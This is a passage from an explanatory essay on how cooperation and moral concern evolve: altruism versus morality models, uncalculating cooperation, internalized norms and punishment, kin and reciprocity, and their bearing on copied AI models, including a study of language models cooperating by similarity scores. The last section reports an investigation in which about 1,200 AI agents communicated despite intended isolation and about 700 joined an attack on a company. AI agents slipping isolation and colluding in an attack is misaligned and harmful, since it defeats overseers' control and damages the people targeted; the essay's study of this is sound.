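The result is similar when agents randomise without a coin toss. Moral agents spread their efforts evenly between 1 and 2 and get about 4.33, while a mutant that puts in either 0.5 or 2.5 gets 4.75.

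Moral agents can avoid the waste by imagining that everyone follows the same plan, such as "work if the coin lands heads and rest if it lands tails", rather than that everyone takes the same action. No mutant can then do better. But Akdeniz and colleagues prove that every equilibrium among such agents is also an equilibrium among altruists with α = σ, so it is hard to tell the two apart by observing a population at equilibrium. The dispute is about which unselfish preference assortment favours, and it leaves intact the argument that assortment can favour one.

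### Valuing the act or valuing the partner

The choice between altruism and morality matters more when circumstances change. Suppose two people get 1 each if both follow an old convention, 3 each if both follow a new one, and nothing if they follow different ones. Where everyone follows the old convention, an altruist keeps to it, because switching alone would leave both partners with nothing. A moral agent with κ above one third switches because everyone would be better off if everyone did, but switching helps only if others follow.

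Alger and Weibull credit the economist Ariel Rubinstein with an example in which a moral visitor is less welcome than a selfish one. Two people who choose the same action get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 2 and the one who chose B gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone chooses A. A selfish visitor chooses B to get 1, as does an altruist, and the local partner gets 2. A fully moral visitor, with κ = 1, chooses at random, because that would be best if everyone did it. The local partner then gets only 1 on average, so the locals would rather meet the selfish visitor.

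Evidence on which motive people have is limited. Alger and Weibull cite a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Bolle and Ockenfels (1990), in which individual moral standards explained behaviour better than altruism did. But *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* points out that a moral agent whose payoffs are sums of money still cares only about outcomes, so this model cannot explain several regularities in experimental behaviour.

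The difference could be greatest where one side has all the power. Suppose that one person gets 10 units of wealth and another gets 2 by chance, that material payoff is the logarithm of wealth, and that the richer person may give some away. A moral agent with κ = 0.5 and an altruist with α = 0.5 both give 2. The moral agent gives because it might have been the poor one, and would then have wanted the rich one to give. Alger and Weibull's result assumes that each person is equally likely to end up in either position. If the richer person knows that it will always be the rich one, an altruist still gives 2, but a moral agent with the same formula gives nothing, because π(x, x) is still its own payoff and no longer includes any chance of being poor.

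## Cooperating without calculating

Travellers often tip waiters in towns they will never visit again. As *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* points out, the waiter is not a relative and will never return the favour, and nobody the traveller knows is watching. Assortment doesn't explain the tip either, unless travellers are unusually likely to meet waiters who share their values. A calculating traveller would keep the money, but only after working out that this was safe. That takes effort, she may get it wrong, and others may think less of her for trying. Selection may therefore have favoured people who do not make the calculation.

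### Mistaking a partner for a stranger

In the repeated donation game, both players knew w, the chance of meeting again, but real agents have to guess it. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that the two possible mistakes lead to very different losses. An agent that helps someone it never meets again loses c, while an agent that cheats a potential long-term partner loses the whole relationship.

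At w = 0.9, reciprocators earned 20 and constant defectors earned 3. Mistaking a lasting partner for a stranger and defecting therefore loses 17, while the opposite mistake, cooperating with a stranger, loses 1. If the other side is a reciprocator, cooperating is better whenever the chance of a lasting relationship is above one in eighteen.

Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. The program paired agents at random, and some pairs played one round while others played repeatedly. Each agent received a number that tended to be higher in repeated games, but the ranges overlapped, so the number could never show for certain which kind of game it was. The agent then chose to play tit-for-tat or to defect throughout. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, and some offspring mutated.

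In one set of simulations, agents formed the most accurate beliefs they could, and selection changed how often they cooperated given those beliefs. At the start, they almost never cooperated when they thought a single round was more likely than a repeated game. With b = 3, c = 1 and half of all pairs playing only once, that belief was wrong 16% of the time. Agents who held it nevertheless evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games averaged five rounds, and 96% of the time when they averaged ten. When clearer evidence cut the error to 7%, agents in the ten-round case cooperated 47% of the time. Cooperation was then only just worthwhile, because it breaks even when the chance of a repeated game is one in eighteen, or 5.6%.

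In another set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, but selection changed how much evidence they needed before concluding that they would not meet again. They evolved to need very strong evidence. With b = 3 and c = 1 again, they cooperated in about 60% of single-round games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

McNally and Tanner objected that the simulated defectors never switched to cooperating, whereas an agent could defect at first and cooperate later. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) answered that selection would then push in the same direction, but less strongly. But this depends on how forgiving partners are. Suppose an agent can defect in the first round and restore cooperation after one round of retaliation. Defecting first saves it 1 but, if the relationship is lasting, loses it 3 with probability 0.9. Cooperating from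 the start is now better only if the chance of a lasting relationship is above 37%, so an agent that puts the chance at 16% should defect.

The simulations also don't explain why selection would favour cooperating without calculating. An agent that multiplied each payoff by its probability would also cooperate at 16%. The evolved agents outperformed only agents that treated an 84% chance as a certainty. Uncertainty can make generosity to apparent strangers a good policy, but a careful calculator would adopt it too. Selection would favour agents that don't calculate only if calculation had some disadvantage of its own.

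### The cost of thinking

One disadvantage of calculating whether to cooperate is that it takes time and attention. In *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, Bear and Rand (2016) modelled agents that can either act on intuition, which responds the same way to every encounter, or give up some of their payoff to deliberate and find out what kind of encounter they are in.

In a simplified version, a share q of encounters repeat, cooperation costs c and deliberation costs d. Suppose that cooperating is worthwhile in the encounters that repeat. An agent that always cooperates wastes c in each of the others, which comes to (1 − q)c per encounter on average. An agent that always checks avoids this waste but pays d every time. Unconditional cooperation is better when

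d > (1 − q)c.

With q = 0.8 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. If deliberation takes 0.3 from the agent's payoff, checking leaves it 0.1 worse off per encounter. If deliberation takes only 0.05, checking leaves it 0.15 better off, and selection favours agents that check and then cheat. The argument therefore gives little reason to expect unthinking cooperation from an AI system that can calculate every case with little effort. Checking also becomes more attractive as lasting relationships become rarer, with the threshold rising to 0.5 at q = 0.5.

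*Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (Bear, Kagan and Rand, 2017) restates and extends the full model, in which the cost of deliberation varies from one encounter to the next. Agents can evolve to cooperate by default and deliberate only when doing so costs less than (1 − q)c. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and q = 0.8, agents deliberate a fifth of the time and so defect in a fifth of one-off encounters. If the highest cost falls below 0.2, they always deliberate and so defect in every one-off encounter.

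This cooperative default is stable only when q is above c/b, while unthinking defection is stable at any q. The result depends on how the costs are distributed. According to *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017), other distributions can also favour agents that defect by default and cooperate after thinking.

Even deliberation that takes little effort is less useful if it is unreliable. Bear, Kagan and Rand also consider agents whose deliberation sometimes mistakes one kind of encounter for the other. In their model, with b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.8, an agent that is right 90% of the time should deliberate only if the effort lowers its payoff by less than about 0.02, because it will sometimes cheat a lasting partner by mistake. At q = 0.9, it does better not to deliberate even if deliberation takes no effort. This applies only to an agent that trusts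 its conclusions too much. One that allowed for its errors would cooperate at q = 0.9 whatever it concluded, so effortless deliberation would do it no harm.

### Cooperating without looking

Calculation can also put partners off. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper seems more dependable than one who first asks how long it is. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, model this with the envelope game. In each round, a helper receives an envelope containing the amount she would get by defecting, usually a little but occasionally a lot. She can open it before deciding whether to cooperate. Her partner sees whether she looked and whether she cooperated, and then stays or leaves for good.

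Suppose the helper gets 1 each time she cooperates, and the game continues with probability 0.9 as long as her partner stays, so the relationship is worth 10 to her. Defecting would get her 2 in nine rounds out of ten and 30 in the other. Her partner gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 20 when she defects.

A helper who looks will take the 30 when she sees it, because the relationship is worth only 10. Her partner loses an average of 1.1 per round by dealing with her, so he would rather leave. A helper who doesn't look can't tell which rounds are tempting. Defecting would get her only 4.8 on average and end the relationship, so she cooperates, and her partner stays as long as she doesn't look. In general, cooperation without looking is stable when the relationship is worth more than the average temptation. If partners tolerate looking, cooperation is stable only when the relationship is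 worth more than the largest temptation.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible. Someone who thinks only of the good she does will sometimes sacrifice a great deal, perhaps even her life, but people trust her more, and the benefits of that trust can outweigh the risk. Hoffman and colleagues also suggest that, because others would distrust them for checking, people may have evolved or learned not to consider whether anyone is watching, which would explain the traveller's tip.

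The model assumes that nobody can look without being noticed. Hoffman and colleagues defend this by noting that looking often takes time or involves asking questions. Still, a person who could secretly glance into the envelope would keep her partner's trust and also get the 30.

Refusing to look is also worthwhile only within a certain range of temptations. If the largest temptation rises from 30 to 100, defecting without looking yields 11.8 on average, more than the relationship is worth. Hoffman and colleagues apply the same reasoning to love, and expect that people may fall out of love after an unexpected success permanently improves their alternatives. An agent that suddenly became much more powerful would be in a similar position.

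*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments on this behaviour. In one, subjects could learn the exact cost of cooperating before deciding whether to cooperate. In the other, the experimenters measured how long subjects spent considering the cost. Subjects calculated less when others could observe how they decided, and observers placed more trust in cooperators who calculated less.

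However, the one replication listed by FORRT, which catalogues replications, failed. It was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024), in which 54% of the studies replicated and effects averaged 45% of their original size. The failure leaves the envelope game with little direct experimental support, though it does not refute the theory on its own.

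### Are people cooperative before they think?

If people cooperate because they have not stopped to calculate, hurrying them should make them more generous in one-off games. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported this pattern in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* describes their hypothesis that people develop cooperative intuitions because cooperation usually brings rewards in daily life, and then carry those intuitions into laboratory games.

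*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by about 17% in games where defecting always paid better. It made no significant difference in games where cooperating could be in a player's own interest, as Bear and Rand's model predicts.

A registered replication by Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) was much less favourable. Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of the 2012 experiments, in which participants decided how much money to contribute to a common project. Some had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least that long. Counting all participants, those who were hurried contributed 8.6 percentage points more of their money than those who had to wait in the original experiment, but 0.4 points less in the replication.

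The difference was 10.4 points among participants who kept to the time limits, but this excludes about two thirds of the hurried group, who answered too late. Those who answered in time may have been more cooperative to begin with or understood the game differently. The comparison that includes everyone is more trustworthy because it preserves the random assignment.

*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven et al., 2020) later analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a small positive effect, but it depended entirely on six experiments that encouraged participants to rely on emotion. Such instructions may partly reveal what the experimenter hopes to see.

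Some experiments even found the opposite. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game*, participants cooperated less when a second task occupied their attention. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports more selfish choices under extreme time pressure, and suggests that people need to think a little to recognise that a familiar habit applies. Overall, the experiments give little reason to think that intuition generally makes people more cooperative. They are a weaker test of whether saving effort shaped human cooperation over evolutionary time, because ten seconds may be too short for much deliberation.

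### A value or a rule of thumb

A person who cooperates without calculating may value cooperation for its own sake, or may be following a rule that usually gets her something else she wants. In one set of Delton and colleagues' simulations, agents cooperated even though they believed they would probably not meet their partner again. In the other, agents cooperated because they mistakenly expected to meet again. Proof that they would not meet again would stop the mistaken agents, but perhaps not those that had evolved to cooperate despite their beliefs. But neither kind of agent was ever certain, so selection never acted on how they would respond to such proof.

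Bear and Rand's agents are easier to classify. They defect in one-off encounters whenever they deliberate, so they cooperate to save effort, not because they value cooperation intrinsically.

Two helpers in the envelope game might both avoid looking, one because she knows she would take the 30 and the other because she doesn't care what the envelope contains. Their partners couldn't tell them apart. If somebody showed both helpers the contents, the first would take the money, and the second would refuse it if she cared enough about her partner. Where temptations are often obvious without looking, a helper's habit of not looking is no longer enough to protect her partner, so the partner has reason to seek out people who care enough to resist.

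The failed replication is some evidence that people don't cooperate merely by rule of thumb. Time to think should make people abandon a rule that doesn't benefit them, but participants who had to wait contributed about as much as those who had to hurry. However, those who waited may not have used the time to think, and Bear, Kagan and Rand note that some participants wrongly believe mutual cooperation gives them the highest payoff.

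What people think about also affects how much they cooperate. *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm* distinguishes deliberating about one's own profit from deliberating about the other player's feelings, and cites experiments by Batson and colleagues in which inducing empathy raised cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. This makes more sense if people care about their partners, at least while thinking about them. If they cooperated only as a shortcut to profit, thinking about the other player's feelings should not make them more generous.

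## Norms that are taught, enforced and internalized

Children learn to queue, share and tell the truth long before they can work out whether doing so benefits them. Adults tell them what to do and praise or scold them, and many children grow up to feel guilty when they break the rules, even if nobody knows. This suggests another way that useful cooperation could become an intrinsic value. Selection may have favoured a general readiness in people to adopt whatever values their group teaches.

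### Altruism as a tax on learning

Herbert Simon's *A Mechanism for Social Selection and Successful Altruism* (1990) starts from how much people depend on what others tell them. Most people avoid hot stoves without ever having touched one, and many believe they should eat less cholesterol without having read the medical evidence. Simon called this readiness to accept instruction docility. Docile people acquire useful skills, along with manners and attitudes that win them support. But nobody can check everything they learn, so a society can also teach docile people to do things that benefit others at their own expense.

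Suppose that docility gives a person d more offspring on average, but the altruism she learns along with everything else reduces that number by c. Simon described this altruism as a tax on the benefits of docility. Docile and selfish people receive the altruists' help equally, so it does not affect the comparison. Docile people therefore leave d − c more offspring than selfish people, and they become more common as long as d is larger than c. For example, if d is 0.5 and c is 0.2, docile people leave 0.3 more offspring on average.

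The tax can't exceed d, and a society with few docile members does best in the long run by demanding little of them until there are more. Some demands, such as voting, hardly affect how many children a person has. A society can therefore easily teach people to vote, even though a single vote almost never decides an election.

A person who could tell which lessons were for her own good would keep those and ignore the rest. Simon answers that people are bad at telling the difference, and that examining every piece of advice would use up much of the benefit of taking it. Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, find this hard to believe of acts that are obviously against a person's own interest, such as going to war or passing up a chance to steal. *Simon's Selection Theory* examines another of his assumptions, that social organizations know better than individuals.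 Where they don't, d is smaller and leaves less room for altruism.

### A gene for internalizing norms

The economist Herbert Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Altruism*, turned Simon's idea into a genetic model. One gene determines whether a person can internalize norms. The version of the gene, or allele, that allows it reduces the carrier's fitness (expected number of offspring) by a share u, because the necessary mental equipment is costly. A useful norm, such as good hygiene or planning for the future, raises the fitness of anyone who internalizes it by a share t. If people without the allele have a fitness of 1, the norm makes up for the cost of the allele when

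(1 − u)(1 + t) > 1.

Gintis's simulations used u = 0.05 and t = 0.3, which gives internalizers a fitness of 1.235.

Someone without the allele could copy the same useful habits without internalizing them, but Gintis argues that she wouldn't want to. What animals want reflects what led to offspring in the past, and human culture changed people's surroundings faster than genes could adapt. Internalization changes what a person wants, so it can correct this mismatch much faster than genetic change can. This helps to explain why selection did not favour the calculating agent of the donation game, who cheated whenever it was safe. That agent's goal was reproductive success itself, and Gintis doubts that any real animal has that goal.

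The allele has trouble spreading while it is rare, however, because a carrier usually has children with a non-carrier. Half of the children inherit the allele, and half of those learn the norm, so only a quarter end up with both. If couples have two children on average, carriers who follow the norm replace only half their number. They can spread only if (1 − u)(1 + t) is above 2, which is far more than 1.235. The threshold is lower if internalizers tend to marry one another, or if children are more likely to take after the parent who follows the norm. Once the allele and the norm are both common, the original condition is enough to keep them common.

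Gintis then adds an altruistic norm, which benefits the group but lowers the fitness of each person who follows it by a share s. Carriers of the allele can learn it from their parents or from other adults, for example through schools, rituals or gossip. If nearly everyone is altruistic, these other adults convert a share γ of the carriers who did not learn the norm at home. The altruistic norm is stable when

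s < γ.

To see why, suppose a few people in this population have internalized the useful norm but not the altruistic one. They avoid the loss s, so they have 1/(1 − s) times as many children as the altruists. Their partners are altruists, so half of each couple's children learn altruism at home, and other adults convert a share γ of the rest. The number of non-altruists is therefore multiplied by (1 − γ)/(1 − s) each generation. If γ = 0.3, this multiplier is 0.78 when s = 0.1, so they die out, and 1.17 when s = 0.4, so they spread.

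At s = 0.1, an altruist's fitness is 1.235 × 0.9, or about 1.11, which is still higher than the fitness of 1 for someone who can't internalize anything. By Simon's reasoning, internalizing stops being an advantage when s reaches about 0.19, however thorough the teaching is. Teaching in the model is also one-sided, since adults outside the family spread altruism but nobody outside the family teaches children to ignore it.

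### Complying only when it pays

Critics of such models object that people do not follow norms blindly. They notice who is doing well and comply when it suits them. Gintis had already allowed for this in *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (2001), where people treat culture as a set of practices they can adopt or abandon. In the 2003 model, he lets internalizers switch to the norms of people with higher fitness. The altruistic norm then survives only if the tendency to switch is weaker than

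(γ − s)/(1 − γ).

This tendency is the chance that an altruist would switch in one generation if everyone around her followed the more profitable norm. With s = 0.1 and γ = 0.3, altruism survives if that chance is below 29%. With s = 0.2 and the same γ, the limit is 14%.

Gintis expects the tendency to be weak in reality, because nothing marks a norm as altruistic or useful. People who believe both immorality and poor hygiene cause disease will not easily give up the rule against one and keep the rule against the other. He also doubts that a gene for telling the two kinds of norm apart would evolve, because it could work only on norms with some recognizable feature, and a group could replace those norms with ones that lack it.

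The reply is plausible for modest demands, but Gintis does not measure how often people switch. He accepts that it fails for large demands, and observes that no society has lasted long when its incentives required people to contribute according to ability and take according to need. Simon similarly mentions that the Soviet Union and China failed to create a "new man".

### Why punishing can be cheaper than cooperating

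Teaching people to cooperate whatever others do may therefore demand too much of them, while teaching them to punish those who don't cooperate may demand much less. Altruistic punishment, the punishing part of strong reciprocity, brings the punisher no later gain.

In *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003) argue that punishment can persist in larger groups than altruistic cooperation can. This is because a cooperator makes a sacrifice every time, however many others cooperate, whereas a punisher makes one only when somebody defects, and so sacrifices almost nothing once cooperation is common. Selection within the group then works only weakly against punishers, and a modest advantage for groups with many punishers can outweigh it.

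Gintis does a similar calculation in his own model. Suppose cooperating lowers fitness by 0.4, which is too much for a norm of cooperation to survive at γ = 0.3. If 80% of the group are willing to punish, they can share the work of lowering each shirker's fitness by 0.4. If 5% of people shirk, and the punishers together lose as much fitness as the shirkers they punish, each punisher loses 0.4 × 0.05/0.8, or 0.025. A norm of punishing is then stable, and even selfish members cooperate to avoid punishment.

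A lone punisher among many defectors would suffer ruinous losses, so it is hard to see how punishment began. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, point out that people often punish free-riders as a group, and only when there are enough punishers to make it worthwhile. Punishment of this kind can spread even if punishers are rare at first.

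Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, watched groups learn to coordinate in this way. Ten students at a time played ten rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a common pool, send messages and punish defectors. Punishment worked better when more students joined in. Each group was one generation, and either left written advice for the next or sent some of its members back to play again. Later generations coordinated their punishment better. This is good evidence that people can pass on a practice of punishment, but the students may have followed the advice only because it helped them in the game.

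Some researchers doubt that punishment evolved to uphold group norms. In *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012) tested that idea against the theory that people punish to get more out of their own exchanges. Wherever the two theories' predictions differed, the subjects behaved as the personal-gain theory predicted.

Second-order free-riders also pose a problem, because they cooperate but leave the punishing to others and so do better than punishers. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can bring about much cooperation without competition between groups. If they are right, punishment began as a way of getting better treatment for oneself. People could still have come to punish out of anger, without calculating what they would gain.

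### Vigilantes and conditional cooperators

In Gintis's model, a person either has the allele or lacks it. In *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, Gavrilets and Richerson (2017) let the strength of internalization vary. Each person in their simulations chooses whether to join a group effort and whether to punish free-riders, weighing material payoff against each act's value under the group's norms. The weight on norms starts near zero and can evolve. Someone who gives norms a weight of 0.3 and payoff a weight of 0.7 will accept a material loss of 3 if the act's value under the norms is more than 7.

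They simulated two kinds of group effort. In "us-vs.-nature" efforts, a group hunts together or defends itself against predators. In "us-vs.-them" efforts, groups compete directly over things like territory and trade routes. Internalization evolved readily in both, but it evolved much more easily, and affected behaviour more, when groups promoted punishing free-riders than when they promoted only participation.

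*Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* (Kido and Takezawa, 2024) repeated the simulations with 121 combinations of norms. The simulated groups had 16 members, half of whom moved to another group each generation. When the norm for punishing was strong enough relative to the norm for cooperating, the average weight on norms rose to between 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80% of people cooperated. When the norm valued cooperation at 1 and punishment at 0.5, only about 3% cooperated. People who internalized such a norm were probably too easy to exploit, so selection removed the capacity to internalize it.

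People varied widely around the averages. Gavrilets and Richerson usually found intermediate levels of internalization, but in some cases there were also a few "oversocialized" people, who would make extreme sacrifices for the group whatever the harm to themselves, and "undersocialized" people, on whom norms had no effect. NIMBioS compares the former to suicide bombers and the latter to psychopaths.

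In the cooperative societies that Kido and Takezawa describe as based on punishment, some people were vigilantes who had strongly internalized the norm of punishing, while the others cared only about their payoffs and cooperated to avoid punishment. Cooperation can therefore exceed 80% even when a large part of the population cooperates for purely instrumental reasons and would stop if the vigilantes disappeared.

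### When half of all actions go unseen

Vigilantes can punish only the actions they see. Odouard and colleagues simulated groups in which about half of all actions go unobserved. In every round, each agent knows its own chance of being seen, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each cooperator gives up c to produce a benefit b for the group, and anyone caught defecting gets no share of the total benefit.

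If cooperating means giving up 1 and a share is worth 2, a calculating agent cooperates when its chance of being seen is at least one half. Internalizers start out calculating in the same way. While most other members of their group cooperate, they gradually come to cooperate regardless of the chance of being seen, but when most defect, they gradually go back to calculating. An internalizer halfway between calculating and always cooperating cooperates when its chance of being seen is at least one quarter.

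Internalizers started as 2% of the population and never became a majority. They made the most difference when they averaged about 10% of it. When benefits were roughly 3 to 3.5 times the cost, adding internalizers usually at least doubled the amount of cooperation that wasn't due to mistakes. The comparison runs began with 2% unconditional cooperators instead, so the gain did not come simply from starting with some cooperative agents.

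Most of the extra cooperation came from the calculating agents, which had not internalized the norm. When internalizers contribute more, everyone's share grows, so an agent caught not cooperating loses more. If the share rises from 2 to 3, a calculating agent cooperates whenever its chance of being seen is above one third, so it cooperates on two thirds of occasions instead of half.

Internalizers also reinforced whatever the majority of their group was doing, which pushed groups towards the extremes. Groups therefore differed more from each other, giving competition between them more variation to act on. In one version of the model, mostly cooperative groups stayed that way 96% of the time if more than a fifth of their members were internalizers, and 76% of the time otherwise. In another version, which placed groups on a map, internalizers helped start new periods of cooperation after long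 periods of defection.

Internalizers did not become more common, because their cooperation put them at a disadvantage. When a group was highly cooperative, they gave up more than anyone else and their numbers fell, which eventually reduced cooperation too. In one set of runs with b/c = 3, they grew to about a third of the population but did not increase cooperation, because they had internalized defection.

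A fully committed internalizer would pass a test of whether it cooperates in secret, but it values cooperation only while most of the agents around it cooperate, and it stops cooperating when they do.

### What people learn to value

All of these models explain a capacity to acquire values, including harmful ones. The condition s < γ contains no term for the benefit to the group, so a norm that harmed everybody could meet it as easily as a generous one, provided that it did not disadvantage its followers too much and enough people taught it. Punishment can also sustain norms regardless of their content. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, it can stabilize food taboos, clothing customs and even female genital cutting.

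The usual explanation for why most norms aren't harmful is that groups with harmful norms do worse. Gintis tested this by simulating 256 groups of 100 people, each with a randomly chosen norm that could help or harm the group. Typically, 5% of each group moved to a neighbouring group every round and left their old group's norm behind. Within 100 rounds, more than 85% of people followed their group's norm, up from 10% at the start, and no harmful norms survived. Groups whose members readily switched to more profitable norms also did worse, and the average tendency to switch fell from 25% to 9%.

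These results depend on large differences between groups. The best norms could double each person's baseline fitness of 1, while following a norm lowered it by at most 0.1. Competition would remove mildly harmful norms much more slowly. It also favours whatever helps a group grow or win, which may include hostility towards other groups.

Those who teach norms may have their own purposes. Simon points out that a society could teach people to seek wealth, power or glory as easily as altruism, if that made the society more successful. *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas* (Gavrilets, 2021) presents a later model in which a group's long-run character depends largely on the balance between material payoffs and the values that an outside authority promotes.

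Even a beneficial norm need not involve concern for anyone. The vigilantes value punishing free-riders, and would still value it if it no longer helped the rest of the group. Someone taught that stealing is wrong except from foreigners might rob a foreigner without guilt.

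## Whom the concern covers: kin, partners and copies

The people who teach a norm determine whom it covers. The other routes to intrinsic cooperation also limit whom the concern covers, though nobody chose those limits. Selection through kinship favours concern for relatives, and selection through reciprocity favours concern for those who can return a favour. The copies that developers make of an AI system are something like its close relatives, but humans are not related to it in this way.

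### Kin, and people who pass for kin

At b = 3 and c = 1, Hamilton's rule, rb > c, favours helping anyone whose relatedness is above one third.

| Recipient | Relatedness r | rb when b = 3 | Benefit needed when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1 | 3 | more than 1 |
| Full sibling | 1/2 | 1.5 | more than 2 |
| Cousin | 1/8 | 0.375 | more than 8 |
| Unrelated stranger | 0 | 0 | no benefit is enough |

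Selection favours helping the copy and the sibling here, but not the cousin or the stranger. It favours helping a cousin only when the cousin gains more than eight times what the helper loses, as when someone takes a small risk to save a cousin from drowning.

People can't see one another's genes, so they have to rely on cues such as having grown up together. Suppose a child helps everyone she grows up with, and 80% of these companions are full siblings while the rest are unrelated. Their average relatedness is 0.4, so rb is 1.2 and selection favours the habit, even though it also benefits an adopted brother. Helping only her true siblings would save her just 0.2 per act on average. If the effort of telling them apart outweighs that saving, selection favours helping them all. She loves her brother, and will probably go on loving him if she learns he was adopted.

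The online essay *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that general human kindness began with this sort of imprecision. On its account, friendship, romantic love and family love evolved before humans could reason explicitly about whom to help, and the feelings blurred into goodwill towards people in general. Aliens that were good at mathematics before they formed large groups might instead have evolved exact instincts, which distinguished a relative who shared half their ancestry from one who shared an eighth. They might never have felt kinship with anyone else. This is speculation, but the sibling example supports part of it, since care spreads beyond kin only where kin are hard to recognise.

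### Partners who can repay or refuse

Reciprocity can include unrelated people, but only if they can give something back. Suppose that w = 0.9 and that a partner can return a favour in only some rounds. Helping him means giving up 1 now for an expected return of 2.7 times the chance that he can help next time, so it is worthwhile only if that chance is above 37%.

Reciprocity also requires that the partner be able to withhold his help. If a master can extract the same work from a captive however he treats him, reciprocity gives the master no reason to treat him well. Infants, most animals and people not yet born can neither return help nor withhold it, so reciprocity does not cover them unless someone else rewards the helper.

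These limits apply to how concern arises, and concern may outlast the conditions that produced it. Someone may befriend a person because the two can help each other. If she comes to value him for his own sake, she will look after him when he becomes too ill to repay her.

### What relatedness means for a copied model

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies have identical parameters, so by analogy with genes their relatedness is 1, and Hamilton's rule seems to favour almost any useful help between them. *Human Values Are Contingent* mentions an old science-fiction speculation that aliens as closely related as ants in a colony would not need a general sense of friendship and reciprocity. The same might seem true of AI copies.

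Relatedness matters in biology because a relative who receives help leaves more offspring carrying the same genes. An AI copy that receives help does not reproduce. The developer decides which model to keep training and how many copies to run, so help between copies affects selection only if it affects those decisions.

Suppose two copies play the donation game during gradient training. If training scores each copy's choice only by that copy's own payoff, cooperating lowers the score by 1 and training discourages it, even though the partner is identical. If the score also includes a share s of the partner's payoff, cooperating changes it by 3s − 1, so training encourages cooperation when s is above one third.

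The share s has the same role as r in Hamilton's rule, but the developer can set it to any value, such as 0 for another copy and 1 for a human user.

Developers may also compare whole models and keep the one that scores higher. If they test each model only with its own copies, a cooperative model gets 2 per copy and a defecting one gets 0. If they test the two models against each other, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Selection therefore favours cooperation only in the first test, even though each model's copies are equally alike in both.

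### Expecting a copy to choose alike

Skyrms's point about correlated strategies applies especially well to copies, since even a self-interested agent can expect its copy to choose as it does. Let q be the chance that the partner's choice changes along with the agent's own. An agent that switches from defection to cooperation loses 1 and gains 3q on average, so it cooperates when q is above one third. Causal decision theorists object that the agent's choice does not cause the copy's choice, so the agent should defect however alike they are.

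*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Oesterheld and colleagues, studies a form of cooperation that avoids this objection. Each player commits in advance to a policy, such as a computer program, which receives a measure of how much the two players' policies differ. A sensible policy cooperates when the difference is small and defects when it is large. If one player switches to a policy of always defecting and the measure detects the change, the other player's policy defects too. In the donation game, the player who switched would then get 0 instead of 2, so each player has a reason to cooperate even without caring about the other.

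An agent that gave a copy's payoff a weight above one third would also cooperate in the donation game, so the game cannot show whether an agent values its copies or only expects them to act as it does. A better test would let the agent give up 1 so that a copy received 3, when the copy had no decision to make, then or later. An agent that valued its copies that much would still give up the 1, but one that only expected them to match its choice would keep it.

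In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had each of nine language models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar its partner was. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell back to zero as the score rose further.

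Another language model then classified the reasons in the players' written reasoning. Maximising their own payoff was important for all of them. As the scores rose, they appealed more often to superrationality, the idea that agents who think alike will choose alike, and they rarely mentioned joint welfare. Written reasoning may not reveal what produced a choice, but here it suggests self-interest rather than concern for similar agents.

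But the self-interested reasoning was often poor. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to high scores even when the prompt said that the scores came from comparing dice rolls or coin tosses. Two other models mostly recognised these scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. People can make similar mistakes; Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that they are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

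The models also overestimated how alike they were. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from the models' answers to very hard exam questions, the scores were low and the models almost always defected. When each model instead judged the similarity itself after reading its partner's answers and reasoning, the pairs got about 62% of the possible gain from cooperating.

Agents may also work together because they want the same thing. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This is strong evidence of coordination but not of mutual concern, because the agents most often gave a shared aim as their reason. However, METR also mentions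 a general inclination to help "peers".

### A taste for AI-written text

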